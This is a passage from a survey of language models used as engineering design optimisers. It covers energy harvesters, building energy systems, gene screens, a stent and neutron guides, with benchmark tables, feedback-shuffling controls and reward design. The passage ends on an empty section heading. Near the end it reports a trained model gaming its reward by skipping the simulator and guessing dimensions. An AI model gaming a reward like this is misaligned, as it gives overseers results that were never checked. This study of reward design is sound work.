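### Six simulations for an energy harvester

In the search part of VEHBench, a model sets six values of a harvester, including the beam's length, the mass at its tip and the electrical load. The design must respect limits on stress, movement and minimum power, and the beam has to resonate at the frequency of the surrounding vibration. Its resonant frequency is

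f = (1/2π) √(3EI / mL³)

where *EI* is the bending stiffness, *m* the effective mass and *L* the length. Anyone who knows this formula can see that a beam that resonates at 72 Hz instead of 50 Hz should be roughly 28% longer. CMA-ES has to discover it by sampling.

| Method | Simulations allowed | Tasks | Valid final designs | Power, share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 6 | 156 | 27% | 10% |
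| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | all 208 | 96% | 39% |
| CMA-ES | 40 | 64 | 58% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | the same 64 | 98% | 40% |
| Published design, unchanged | 0 | all 208 | 100% | 31% |

*Invalid designs count as zero power.*

The headline figures, 27% and 96%, come from different sets of tasks, but this makes little difference. Gemini failed on only 8 of the 208 tasks, so its success rate on any 156 of them is no lower than about 95%. On the 64 tasks where CMA-ES had 40 simulations, Gemini was still well ahead with at most six simulations.

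Two other features of the comparison matter more. CMA-ES updates its sampling distribution only after a full batch, which here was eight designs, so with six simulations it never made an update. Its 27% is in effect the success rate of six random designs. The models also received more information than CMA-ES. In the example reply that Su and colleagues give, the simulator lists every measurement and adds the hint "frequency too high; increase mass or length".

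The last row of the table is the least favourable to the models. Each task comes from a published harvester, and returning that design unchanged satisfies every limit and delivers 31% of the reference power. Of the twelve models tested, only Gemini delivered more. The other eleven produced valid designs on 33% (MiMo-V2.5-Pro) to 68% (DeepSeek-R1) of tasks.

One evaluation of this simulator takes about half a millisecond, so a classical optimiser could run thousands in the time a language model takes to write one reply. Nobody designing a real harvester with this simulator would stop after six evaluations. The limit of six is meant to imitate a slow simulator, and the result is relevant only to simulators of that kind.

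### An energy system for an office building

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) reports a comparison with a better control. The task was to find the combination of solar panels, batteries, heat pumps and other equipment that would cost least over 25 years for an office building in southern Italy. Each design consists of seven on/off choices and 18 sizes or efficiencies. The simulator then finds the cheapest way to run the equipment in every hour of a year, so this loop also leaves some of the numbers to a numerical method.

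Claude Code edits the design file, changing one to three related values at a time. A script blocks impossible designs before simulation, keeps a revision only if it lowers the cost, and otherwise restores the previous file. The model also writes down what it expects from each change, so a reader can check its reasoning afterwards.

The control is an evolution strategy that starts from the same design and accepts changes by the same greedy rule, but makes one to three changes at random. Each method had ten runs.

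| Method | Simulations per run | Runs within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there | Median final cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 300 | 0 of 10 | – | 4.053 |
| TPE | 300 | 0 of 10 | – | 3.596 |
| Evolution strategy | 300 | 5 of 10 | 192 | 3.557 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 | 3.526 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 | 3.526 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 10 of 10 | 18 | 3.526 |

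The models did at least as well as the evolution strategy with a sixth of the simulations, and all ten Opus runs ended on the same best design. The evolution strategy used the same acceptance rule, so the difference must come from the choice of changes. For example, a model routinely enlarges the solar panels and their inverter together, which random mutation rarely does.

The best design costs only about €43,000 less over 25 years than the best one from TPE, and Buonanno and colleagues point out that this difference is smaller than the uncertainty in their assumptions. The 1% threshold also makes TPE look worse than it was, since TPE's best run missed the threshold by only about €8,000.

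The problem also suits a language model because the model can work out several of the best values from the cost breakdown and set them all at once. Efficiency costs nothing in this simulator, so every efficiency should be at its maximum, and the solar panels and battery should also be at their upper limits. The evolution strategy receives only a single total and has to raise each value separately.

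A run cost $1.61 to $2.26 with Opus and $0.63 to $1.28 with Haiku, and usually took 11 to 17 minutes. One simulation takes about 7 seconds on an ordinary computer, so 300 take 35 minutes, and the classical methods were cheaper here. Running 50 simulations with Opus becomes cheaper than running 300 without it once each simulation costs more than about one cent.

Greedy acceptance caused the two failed Sonnet runs. Early on, while the design had no other source of heat, Sonnet concluded that it needed an 800 kW heat pump. Sonnet never tested this again, and greedy acceptance never returned it to a worse design that might have led it to do so. Both runs ended with designs that cost about €136,000 more than the best one, which has a 700 kW heat pump. One run of the evolution strategy also got stuck, with far too few solar panels and a cost of €4.78 million.

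### Problems with their identity hidden

A design problem about a harvester or a heat pump contains much that the model can recognise. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) removed these cues by giving models only the allowed range of each value and the history of their own proposals and scores. Each method had 50 trials per problem. The table gives the number of problems on which each method found the better solution, averaged over GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

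| Hidden problem | Model against CMA-ES | Model against Centaur, a hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas, 2 values | 82–18 | 81–19 |
| 100 physical systems, 2 values | 40–60 | 33–67 |
| 48 standard test functions, 2 values | 26–22 | 23–25 |
| 48 standard test functions, 5 values | 13–35 | 10–38 |

The models often moved in a nearly straight line. Redko and colleagues divided the distance between the start and end of each search by the length of its path, which gives 1 for a straight line and about 0.14 for a random walk. The models averaged between 0.53 and 0.68, and CMA-ES between 0.11 and 0.18. In another test, the researchers showed the models ten random points with their scores. The next proposal was always close to the best of these points, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian optimisation.

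The researchers' explanation is that a line-like search does well if the line happens to point downhill towards a good solution. It usually finds one when many acceptable solutions are scattered around the space, as in the random formulas, and does badly when the only good solution lies off the line. This explanation fits most of the table, but it fits DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on the random formulas less well. There, the model won 89 of 100 comparisons with CMA-ES while exploring 71% of the space, more than CMA-ES did.

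Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, found a similar weakness on the Rosenbrock function, a classic test for optimisers:

f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)²

The function has its minimum value, zero, at (1, 1), at the bottom of a narrow curved valley. The straight line there from (0, 0), where the function equals 1, passes through (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 6.5. The score therefore gets much worse partway along this line, and a search that follows it is likely to turn back. The valley floor runs through (0.5, 0.25), where the function is only 0.25.

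The study gave Llama 3.3 70B 30 evaluations without naming the function it was minimising. Two standard forms of Bayesian optimisation descended the valley smoothly, while the model jumped about and converged more slowly. Almasi and colleagues also split the job between two agents, one to weigh exploration against refinement and one to propose the point. This was steadier, but the strategy agent treated slow progress along the valley as stagnation and switched to exploring when it should have carried on. The two agents roughly matched Bayesian optimisation at tuning the settings of a machine-learning training run. Llama 3.3 is well behind current models, so these results may be a poor guide to how a newer one would perform.

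### Where the lead comes from

A common explanation for the models' successes is that they have some knowledge of the problem, simulation budgets are small, and classical methods work poorly when there are many design values to choose. These studies best support the role of knowledge, though there are exceptions.

Buonanno and colleagues repeated the Opus and Haiku runs without the file listing the equipment's prices, efficiencies and lifetimes. Opus still ended on the best design in eight of ten runs, down from all ten, and Haiku did about as well as before. The models' lead therefore came from either the simulator's detailed output or what they had learned in training, not from that file. The researchers say their experiment can't separate the two.

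Redko and colleagues varied how familiar the task was in another way, using small programs for graphics processors. Models wrote them either in CUDA, a common language, or in a much rarer one called TVM IR. Over several rounds of feedback, the number of correct programs generally rose in CUDA but fell in TVM IR, so feedback apparently helped only when the model knew enough to use it. When the researchers switched from usual to unusual input sizes, a classical search program beat the models on about 70% of programs.

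The exception is the random formulas, where the models beat CMA-ES by 82 to 18 even though they had nothing familiar to recognise. General knowledge of how to search may therefore be enough for some problems. A cleaner test would be to run the same engineering problem twice, once with its values named and once with them labelled x1, x2 and so on.

Small simulation budgets help language models against classical optimisers, because prior knowledge matters most before the results come in. On the harvesters, CMA-ES went from 10% of the reference power with six simulations to 31% with 40, though on different sets of tasks. On the building, the evolution strategy's best run came within 0.23% of the best design after 300 simulations. But classical methods can also win on small budgets, as they did with 30 evaluations on Rosenbrock and 50 on the hidden physical systems.

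Many design values seem to favour a language model only when it understands them well enough to reduce them to a few, and otherwise they hurt it at least as much as they hurt CMA-ES. On the standard test functions, with the problem hidden, the models were narrowly ahead with two values but lost heavily with five. In the stent run, 1,650 values were no obstacle because Astra set whole families of crowns together, which left only a few dozen numbers to search over.

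### Combining the two

If language models make good first guesses and optimisers can refine them through many small, precise adjustments, it makes sense to use both. The simplest hybrid runs the model first and then the optimiser. Tosca improved the stent further after Astra had changed its proportions, and BOBYQA improved most of the detector designs. The order matters because a local optimiser can't repair a poor choice of structure. BOBYQA could not change how finely a tracking station divides its surface, and it did not improve GPT-5's spectrometer.

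Centaur, the hybrid in Redko and colleagues' table, combines CMA-ES with a language model at every step. CMA-ES proposes a point, the model may replace it with its own, and CMA-ES updates its search using the result in either case. Centaur beat the language model alone on the physical systems and the five-value functions, but did much worse on the random formulas. CMA-ES alone compared similarly with the language model, so it isn't clear how much the language model added to Centaur.

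Another hybrid wraps the model in a tree search, which repeatedly chooses an earlier design to develop further and asks the model for several variations on it. This removed the straight-line pattern but explored too widely. The search covered between 79% and 96% of the space on average, which left too few trials to refine any design. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of settings.

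The model can also adjust the optimiser instead of proposing designs, as Gemini did for topology optimisation, or pick from designs that an optimiser generates. In a side experiment, Su and colleagues gave four models 46 harvester problems in two forms. The models picked the one valid design out of five between 33% and 65% of the time, against 20% by chance, but wrote a valid design themselves in one attempt only 4% to 9% of the time. Gemini's writing score was low partly because many of its answers broke off halfway, but the other three models gave readable answers and still did far better at choosing than at writing.

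Simply making an optimiser available may not be enough. The neutron-instrument agents had one among their tools and still missed their target.

### When to stop

The stopping rule can hurt results as much as a poor search. VEHBench ends a search at the first valid design, even though the task is to maximise power. Gemini used an average of 2.6 of its six simulations, and its valid designs delivered only 41% of the reference power. In one example from Su and colleagues, the search ended at 9.8 microwatts on the second simulation, with four unused, although the brief asked for at least 15.

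Buonanno and colleagues instead told the agent never to stop before 50 experiments. One Haiku session still stopped after 36, leaving a small boiler in the design that added nearly €12,000 to the cost. Most of the Opus runs made no further gains after about 30 simulations, but only running more simulations could show this.

Stopping after a run of failures is a common compromise, but on the Rosenbrock function it can end a search too early, because steady progress along the narrow valley can look like no progress. The threshold should depend on how noisy the score is. The building simulator always gives the same cost for the same design, so even a gain of a few hundred euros is real. On the stent, the gains in the last two rounds were too small to distinguish from rebuild noise, so stopping before those rounds would have lost no measurable improvement.

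## Does the model use the measurements?

A design that improves from round to round is weak evidence that the model used the simulator's results, because the improvement could also come from more attempts, ideas the model already had, or repeated requests to do better. To check, researchers withhold or falsify the results and see whether the designs get worse. In a 2025 test, three older models did as well with false results as with true ones. Several newer models have since done better with true results, in some cases by almost half and in others by less than a tenth. Evidence from physical design is still limited.

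### Why a rising curve proves little

Progress charts usually plot the best score so far, which can never get worse. Suppose a model designs fifteen stents without seeing any results, and their strains follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.150 and a standard deviation of 0.010. On average, the best of the first five will have a strain of about 0.138, and the best of all fifteen about 0.133. The chart will show an improvement of more than 10%, fast at first and slower later, as it would if the model were learning from the results.

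Four controls help distinguish learning from luck and prior knowledge. With *no feedback*, the model takes the same number of turns and sees which designs it has tried, but not how they performed. *Shuffled feedback* attaches real measurements to the wrong designs. *Placebo feedback* keeps as much of the real procedure as possible, including the prompt, the number of rounds and the overall progress reported, and breaks only the link between each design and its result. In practice, researchers often make a placebo by shuffling. *Independent resampling* gives the model the same number of attempts, each starting from the original prompt with no history. *The Little Scientist* (2026), a study of whether the scientific method helps an agent, includes such a condition under the name "one-shot null".

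In the steel bar example, bars 10, 15 and 20 mm thick sink by 16.7, 4.9 and 2.1 mm. A shuffled report might list these deflections as 2.1, 16.7 and 4.9 mm. A model that used the report would next try a bar slightly thicker than 10 mm, because 10 mm would appear to be almost thick enough. A model that relied on the bending formula would still choose about 20.5 mm, so its success would not show that it had used the report.

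Each control has a weakness. Shuffled feedback is false as well as uninformative, so it can make a model do worse than it would with no feedback. Resampling removes the list of earlier designs, so the model may repeat one of them.

### Three models that ignored the results

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses which genes to switch off in laboratory experiments to find "hits", genes whose loss changes a cell in a particular way. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation.

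Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the experimental results had contributed to this success. They used five sets of recorded laboratory data, each covering more than 18,000 genes, and looked up the outcome whenever the agent chose a gene. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. It saw the true outcomes in one version and randomly permuted outcomes in the other.

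| Model | Hits with true outcomes | Hits with permuted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

*Averages over the five datasets, with five runs on each.*

In 15 comparisons between a model's two versions on the same dataset, the version given true outcomes had the higher number in only six. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models chose genes using prior knowledge and did not adapt to the experiments.

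The two small models were probably too weak at the task to use any feedback. Choosing genes at random found 30.3 hits on average, so Qwen did no better than chance and Llama only slightly better. Claude's result is more informative, because its choices clearly reflected some knowledge of the genes, yet seeing the outcomes didn't improve them.

The outcomes contained usable information in at least one dataset, where a Gaussian process that used Llama's internal representations of the genes found 148 hits and Llama found 39. But the Gaussian process did worse than Llama on three of the other four datasets.

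### Newer models on similar tasks

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and different laboratory data. The data record how switching off each of about 8,000 genes changes how a cell looks under the microscope. In each of ten rounds, a model chose 100 genes, looking for ones that affect one measured feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The researchers used ten features and ran each condition ten times per feature.

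| Feedback | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled | – | 18.4 |
| True | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True, with more measurements and a list of hypotheses | – | 31.4 |

*Average number of hits. Random choice found 11.0.*

True feedback raised Sonnet 4.6's total hits by 44%. The gain disappeared when the feedback was shuffled. On the three features with the fewest hits, Sonnet 4.6 then found 26% to 41% fewer than with no feedback, because false hits led it to keep testing unproductive families of genes. The model was therefore acting on the outcomes it was given, whether or not they were true.

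After finding one hit in a group of proteins that work together, Sonnet 4.6 tested the rest of the group. This helped much more on some features than on others. Feedback raised the number of hits from 17 to 43 on one feature, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another. Ordinary code also found the five most common beginnings of the hits' names and added them to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so the code did part of the pattern-finding.

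Sonnet 4.5 gained so little from feedback that the difference could be due to chance. But 45% of the genes it named were not among those available, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and the program replaced these with random ones. Sonnet 4.5 may have drawn sensible conclusions from the results but failed to follow the instructions for choosing genes. Wainrib and colleagues caution that Sonnet 4.6 also differs in other ways, including its knowledge of biology.

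In *Biology-in-the-loop* (September 2026), Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues tested more model families on CRISPR screens, laboratory experiments that switch thousands of genes off or on. The models again chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, this time using recorded data from 20 screens. In the control, the models saw which genes they had already tested but not which were hits.

Every model tested both with and without the outcomes did better with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice with the outcomes and 4.38 times as many without them. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Seeing the outcomes increased hits by only 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for GLM-5.1, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.6.

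One likely reason is that the models knew more about these experiments at the start, which left less for feedback to add. Each screen came with a description of the cells, the drug and the purpose of the experiment. Without seeing any outcomes, Gemini found more than four times as many hits as random choice, whereas Sonnet 4.6, given little more than the name of an image measurement, found fewer than twice as many. The two studies also used different models and data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

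Gemini probably didn't use some of the information. Edwards and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes based on outcomes as they accumulate. When Gemini chose the genes for the first three rounds and the network chose them for the other seven, they found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice.

### Changing the results and watching the next proposal

Comparing final scores requires many complete runs. A test that takes less computation is to replay one run up to a chosen point, alter the simulation results, and compare the model's next proposals with those it makes from the original results.

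*Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, October 2026) did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model had 20 trials to find good training settings for adapting neural operators, which are neural networks trained to imitate a physics simulator. Each trial trained a network and scored its predictions against simulated data.

The researchers reassigned the scores among the settings the model had already tried. Any change to a prompt can alter the answer, so for comparison they also rewrote the true scores in scientific notation, such as 1.29e-2 for 0.0129. They measured the distance between two proposals on a scale where changing one categorical setting, such as the type of optimiser, counts as 0.083.

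Reassigning the scores moved the next proposal further than rewriting them did in all 18 runs, by a median of 0.085. In 50% of its proposals, the model changed how far ahead the network learned to predict, compared with 14% when it answered the original prompt again. So the scores clearly affected its decisions. Chan and Mora Jimenez note that this doesn't show the changes were rational or improved the network.

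The model's first proposal, made before it had any scores, typically beat about 92% of randomly chosen settings. In complete runs the model beat the classical optimiser TPE 35 times out of 36, but its good starting point may account for much of that lead.

### The stent with its strains shuffled

Starostina and colleagues applied the same idea to a physical design. They restarted GPT-6 Astra from two points in its clean run on the stent, one just after the first round and one just before the best design. From each point, Astra continued twice with the real results and twice with shuffled ones. The eight continuations cost $15 in total.

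The shuffled versions swapped strains between crowns of the same kind. Each crown's cell-by-cell data moved with its summary, so Astra could not detect the swap by comparing the two. Each continuation ended when Astra submitted its next designs, which the researchers built but did not simulate. They had decided what to measure before they saw any designs.

After the first round, Astra submitted six designs based on shuffled results and predicted the three most strained crowns in each. Of these 18 predictions, 14 were among the five most strained crowns in the shuffled results. Only one was among the five most strained in the real simulation results, which is about what random guessing would give. When Astra had the real results, 12 of its 18 predictions were among the five crowns that were actually most strained.

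The design changes in that round could not show the same effect because Astra was mainly responding to problems that remain after shuffling, such as a broken shortening limit. The researchers had said in advance that they expected no difference there.

Just before the best design, Astra was adjusting individual crowns, and its designs differed between real and shuffled results. With real results, one continuation widened crowns according to their strain, and the other lengthened three of the five most strained crowns. With shuffled results, neither continuation targeted the crowns that were actually most strained.

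But Astra followed the false data only in part. Its main reinforcement did not move to the crowns that were worst in the shuffled results. Instead, Astra changed shared settings, shortening the legs and in one case widening the struts, and the reason isn't clear from the control. Two smaller decisions did follow the false numbers: where Astra used spare diameter and, in one continuation, which linked crowns it reinforced. Each version had only two continuations of one round each, so the researchers describe the result as "a consistent pattern, not a statistic".

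The researchers also tested where Astra's first idea in the pilot sessions, the uniform struts, came from. Without the table of crown strains, Astra proposed the same kind of change but went only about half as far. When they kept the numbers but removed the physics from the prompt, Astra moved a link away from one of the simulation's artificial supports. This did not reduce the strain, and the stent shortened by 66% more. Each variant was a single call, but the results suggest that the first idea came from Astra's knowledge of stents and that the measurements affected how far Astra took it.

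### Two studies that found no clear benefit

In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, November 2026), the language model edits the settings of a statistical program rather than choosing designs directly. The program predicts how well variants of a protein will work, and its settings include the rule for choosing which variants to measure next. The researchers used recorded laboratory data from 36 experiments. The program started with 96 measurements and received 96 more in each of six rounds.

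Claude Opus 5 revised the settings every round in the full loop, but made only one recommendation, at the start, in a simpler version. On a measure of how well the program found the best variants, the full loop scored 0.391 and the single recommendation scored 0.390. Default settings with randomly chosen measurements scored 0.349. On a measure of how well the program ranked all the variants, the full loop scored slightly lower than the single recommendation, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

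Repeated feedback thus had no detected advantage, although Zeng and Luo stress that they have not shown the two versions to be equivalent. The prediction program learned from every new batch in both versions, so the comparison tested only the language model's later revisions, not the usefulness of the later measurements overall. A separate search found settings that ranked the variants better than the default ones, which suggests that there were better settings for the model to find.

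In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used placebo feedback in a study of software testing. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrote tests to catch faulty programs. In the second and third rounds, the models received feedback on which faulty programs each of their earlier tests had caught. The placebo feedback reported the same number of catches but randomly reassigned them among the tests.

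| Tasks | Real minus placebo, Qwen2.5 | Real minus placebo, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 114 tasks | +0.13 | −0.50 |
| 138 further tasks | +1.99 | +0.28 |
| The same 138, with equal numbers of usable tests | −0.30 | +0.78 |

*Differences in the share of faulty programs caught, in percentage points.*

Only the 1.99-point difference is distinguishable from zero, and it disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of usable tests. It may therefore have come from having more usable tests to choose from rather than from feedback on which earlier tests had worked. Liang and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and their data neither establish nor rule out a benefit of that size. The placebo also included the models' overall progress, so the experiment doesn't test whether that information helped.

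The study also supports using resampling as a control, because in a loop, building on earlier work can work less well than starting again. Three independent calls caught 6 to 19 percentage points more of the faulty programs than a method that made one call and then used ordinary code to mutate the resulting tests, although both methods had the same number of candidates.

### A changed decision is not yet a better design

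Only one of these studies had a conventional physics simulator in the loop.

| Study | Source of the results | Effect of true results |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Recorded laboratory data | No benefit detected |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Recorded laboratory data | 44% more hits for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Recorded laboratory data | 8% to 10% more hits for two models |
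| Zeng and Luo | Recorded laboratory data | No benefit from repeated feedback detected |
| Liang and colleagues | Program tests | No clear benefit over a placebo |
| Chan and Mora Jimenez | Training runs scored on simulated data | Next proposal changed |
| Starostina and colleagues | Finite element simulations | Predictions and some design changes followed the results |

Model capability explains part of the disagreement. The three models that ignored the outcomes in 2025 were already old by then, and the models in the software study were small. A model has to be good enough at the task to turn a conclusion into a valid proposal, which Sonnet 4.5 often failed to do. But capability can't explain all of it, because Opus 5 is newer than Sonnet 4.6 and showed no detectable gain from repeated feedback on the protein task.

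The number of feedback rounds probably matters too. The models in the software study received feedback only twice, and the agent in the 2025 gene study received it four times before its last choice. Sonnet 4.6 received it nine times, and its lead over the version without feedback grew over the rounds. More rounds don't guarantee a large benefit, though, since the models on the CRISPR screens also received outcomes nine times without one.

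The studies also measured different things. One test is to alter the simulation results and see whether the model's next proposal changes. If it never does, the results can't be helping the model. But a model that overreacts to every fluctuation would also change its proposals, so a change doesn't show that feedback improves its designs.

For the stent, Astra's adjustments to individual crowns depended on the real strains, but most of them came in the last two rounds, when the gains were within rebuild noise. Most of the improvement came in the first round, before Astra had seen results for any of its own designs. The middle rounds may well have depended on the measurements, but the researchers did not test them.

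A stronger test would complete whole runs, some with true results and others with shuffled results, and simulate every design. Each run would take about 30 processor-hours for the stent, but the test is practical for problems with fast simulators. For the office building's energy system, twenty runs of each kind with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost roughly $25 to $50. The test would have to drop the rule that restores the previous design after a failed change, because the model could infer from it which changes had really worked.

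## Scoring designs, training on the score and gaming it

A score turns a simulation's measurements into one number. A loop can use it to choose between designs, and a training procedure can use it to change the model. With a carefully graded score, a small model went from solving 11% of a set of neutron-beam problems to 77%. But a score can reward designs that don't do the job, and a good search tends to find them.

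### Limits, penalties and gates

The simplest way to score the steel bar from the opening example is to minimise its mass and reject any bar that sinks by more than 2 mm. This makes the 2 mm a *hard limit*. Every invalid bar gets the same "fail", so the score doesn't show a search which changes would bring the bar closer to passing.

A *penalty* gives the search a direction by adding an amount to the score that grows with the violation. Suppose the score, to be minimised, is the mass in kilograms plus 0.1 for every millimetre beyond the limit. The lowest-scoring bar is then 14.4 mm thick, weighs 1.7 kg, sinks by 5.6 mm and scores 2.05, while the lightest valid bar scores 2.39. The search has minimised the score correctly, but the bar it found is far too flexible. The lowest-scoring bar meets the limit only if the penalty is at least 0.4 per millimetre.

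Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous agentic design for photonics*, used penalties to design an electrode that carries a microwave signal along an optical chip. Their score, to be maximised, was

score = −[α + 5((Z − 50)/50)² + 50((n − 2.20)/2.20)²]

Here α measures how much of the signal is lost, *Z* is the electrode's impedance in ohms, and *n* is an index that sets the signal's speed, which should match that of the light. Missing a target by 10% adds a penalty of 0.05 for impedance and 0.5 for the index, so the weights make speed ten times as important as impedance. In 45 rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 roughly halved the loss and raised the impedance from about 40 ohms to between 43 and 44. The best design still missed the 50-ohm target by at least 12%, so a hard limit of 10% would have rejected it.

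A *gate* is a check that a design must pass before its performance counts. In another of Kharel and colleagues' tasks, the agent arranged regions of treated silicon in a light modulator. A gate rejected any design with a region too narrow to manufacture or with no electrical contact before it was simulated. A gate also prevents good performance elsewhere from making up for an impossible feature.

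### NeutronGym's reward

NeutronGym, the neutron-instrument environment, combines gates with a graded score. In its main training task, the model designs a neutron guide, a straight channel with mirrored walls that carries neutrons towards a sample. The model sets the guide's entrance width, its exit width and the quality of its mirror coating. The guide's beam must match the beam of a hidden design to within 5% in both spot size and divergence (how widely the neutrons' directions spread). Ding and Do call this family of tasks *guide match*.

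The environment checks each design in four levels:

1. The design sets exactly the allowed values, all within their ranges. This needs no simulation.
2. A short simulation finishes.
3. A full simulation records at least 500 events at the monitor that matters.
4. The measurements meet the target.

Each of the first three levels is worth 0.25. A design that passes all three receives

reward = 0.75 + 0.25 min(r, 2)

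where *r* is the allowed error divided by the largest actual error. An *r* above 1 therefore meets the target.

| Design | *r* | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation finishes, but the monitor records only 300 events | – | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Spot size 4% off, divergence 20% off | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.81 |
| Spot size 1% off, divergence 2% off | 5/2 = 2.5, capped at 2 | 0.75 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 |

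The reward rises gradually as a design's error shrinks. A design that narrowly misses the target and one that narrowly meets it both earn about 1.00, and a design earns the maximum only if its error is at most half the tolerance. So a slightly better design earns more than a poor one even when both are far from meeting the target.

### Training a small model

A loop changes only the model's prompt, while *reinforcement learning* changes the model's weights so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. This trial-and-error training also produced some of the particle-detector designs. Ding and Do used a version called GRPO, in which the model writes eight alternative next moves from the same point in a task. GRPO compares each move's reward with the average of the eight, then makes above-average moves more likely and below-average moves less likely. If all eight earn the same reward,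 the model learns nothing from them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 300 practice tasks from each family. Training on guide match took about three and a half hours on one GPU. They then tested the model on 300 tasks outside the practice range, with guides of 12.5 to 16 m instead of 6 to 12 m, and gave it ten turns per task.

| Task family | What the design must match | Solved before training | Solved after training |
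|---|---|---|---|
| Guide match | Spot size and divergence of a beam | 11.3% | 76.7% |
| SANS match | Beam width at two points in a scattering instrument | 26.0% | 44.3% |
| Chopper | Average wavelength and spread of a pulsed beam | 2.0% | 46.7% |
| Bender | Wavelengths that pass through a curved guide | 23.0% | 75.7% |

A second training run on guide match reached 69.0%. The other three results each come from a single run, and the method can be unstable. When Ding and Do trained one model on three families together, it solved 55.0% of the chopper tasks. With a different random seed, it solved only 2.3%, about the same as with no training. Longer training didn't always help. On another set of guide tasks, the model solved 50.0% after 120 updates, 73.0% after 220 and only 56.7% after 340, although its reward in training was still rising.

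When the reward counted only passes and failures, the trained model solved 16.7% of the guide tasks, 60 percentage points fewer than with partial credit. Each update used eight groups of eight moves. With partial credit, the moves in five to seven of these groups usually earned different rewards, which gave the model something to learn from. With pass or fail, most updates had no such group. Even the untrained model reached the third level in every guide task, so credit for coming closer to the target probably mattered more than credit for the lower levels. But the experiment removed both kinds of credit at once, and it compared only one run with each reward.

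Training the model to imitate its own successes made it worse. Its success rate fell from 40.3% to 31.3% on an earlier version of the guide tasks, and it also fell in two attempts on a scattering task. Ding and Do suggest that the model learned moves that had worked in situations it could already handle, then made them in situations where they failed. In reinforcement learning, it also practised on situations that had led to failure.

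### How much the training achieved

The guide tasks have only three design values, so classical methods can also solve them. Ding and Do's best classical optimiser was coordinate descent, which changes one value at a time. They also wrote a formula that estimates the three values directly from the optics of the guide.

| Method on guide match | Simulations or turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 10 | 13.3% |
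| Coordinate descent | 30 | 73.7% |
| Optics formula, then coordinate descent | 10 | 81.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 10 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained | 10 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained | 10 | 99% |

*The last two rows cover the first 100 tasks, of which the trained model solved 76. The optics formula alone solved 27.7% of all 300.*

The gap between 81.0% and 76.7% could easily be due to chance. The trained model therefore did about as well as a search that used the physics formula, without being given the formula itself. But there is little reason to train a model just to design these guides, because the larger models solved almost every task without training, and a simulation takes about 33 milliseconds, so a classical search can run 30 of them in a second.

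Some of the successes were also marginal. When Ding and Do re-simulated the trained model's 230 passing designs with three new random seeds, 80% passed every time and 5% failed every time.

### Training on geometry, simulation and revision

In *Tool-Augmented Agent for Closed-loop Optimization, Simulation, and Modeling Orchestration*, Deng, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on mechanical parts such as flanges and brackets. Their system, COSMO-Agent, chooses a part's dimensions and one of five materials. Its tools then build the geometry, run a finite element simulation, extract the largest displacement and stress, and calculate the cost. The model revises the part until all three are within their limits.

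The reward has three terms:

- Meeting one limit earns 0.2, meeting two earns 0.5 and meeting all three earns 1.0.
- Each tool call or response after the first valid design costs 0.02, up to a total of 0.1.
- A properly formatted final answer that matches the last simulated design earns another 0.1.

Training raised the share of tasks in which COSMO-Agent met all limits from 26.0% to 74.5%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 67.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 36.0%, though both models are about a year old and neither was trained on these tasks. On 100 tasks with five kinds of part absent from its training, COSMO-Agent scored 75.0% and Gemini scored 57.0%. However, Gemini gave a readable final answer in only 60 of these tasks, and 57 of those answers met every limit. COSMO-Agent's lead on new parts therefore came from formatting its answers correctly, which is useful in an automated system, rather than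 from better engineering.

The reward came from the record of tool calls. Deng and colleagues also tried ignoring this record and scoring only a simulation of the final answer, but success fell to 36.0%. The model made an average of 2.6 tool calls instead of 6.7, because it often skipped the simulator and guessed the dimensions. Partial credit may have encouraged this, since a guess that meets two of the three limits still scores 0.5. When the reward comes from the record, a design gets no credit for meeting limits unless the model simulated it.

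### Training a model to write the solver

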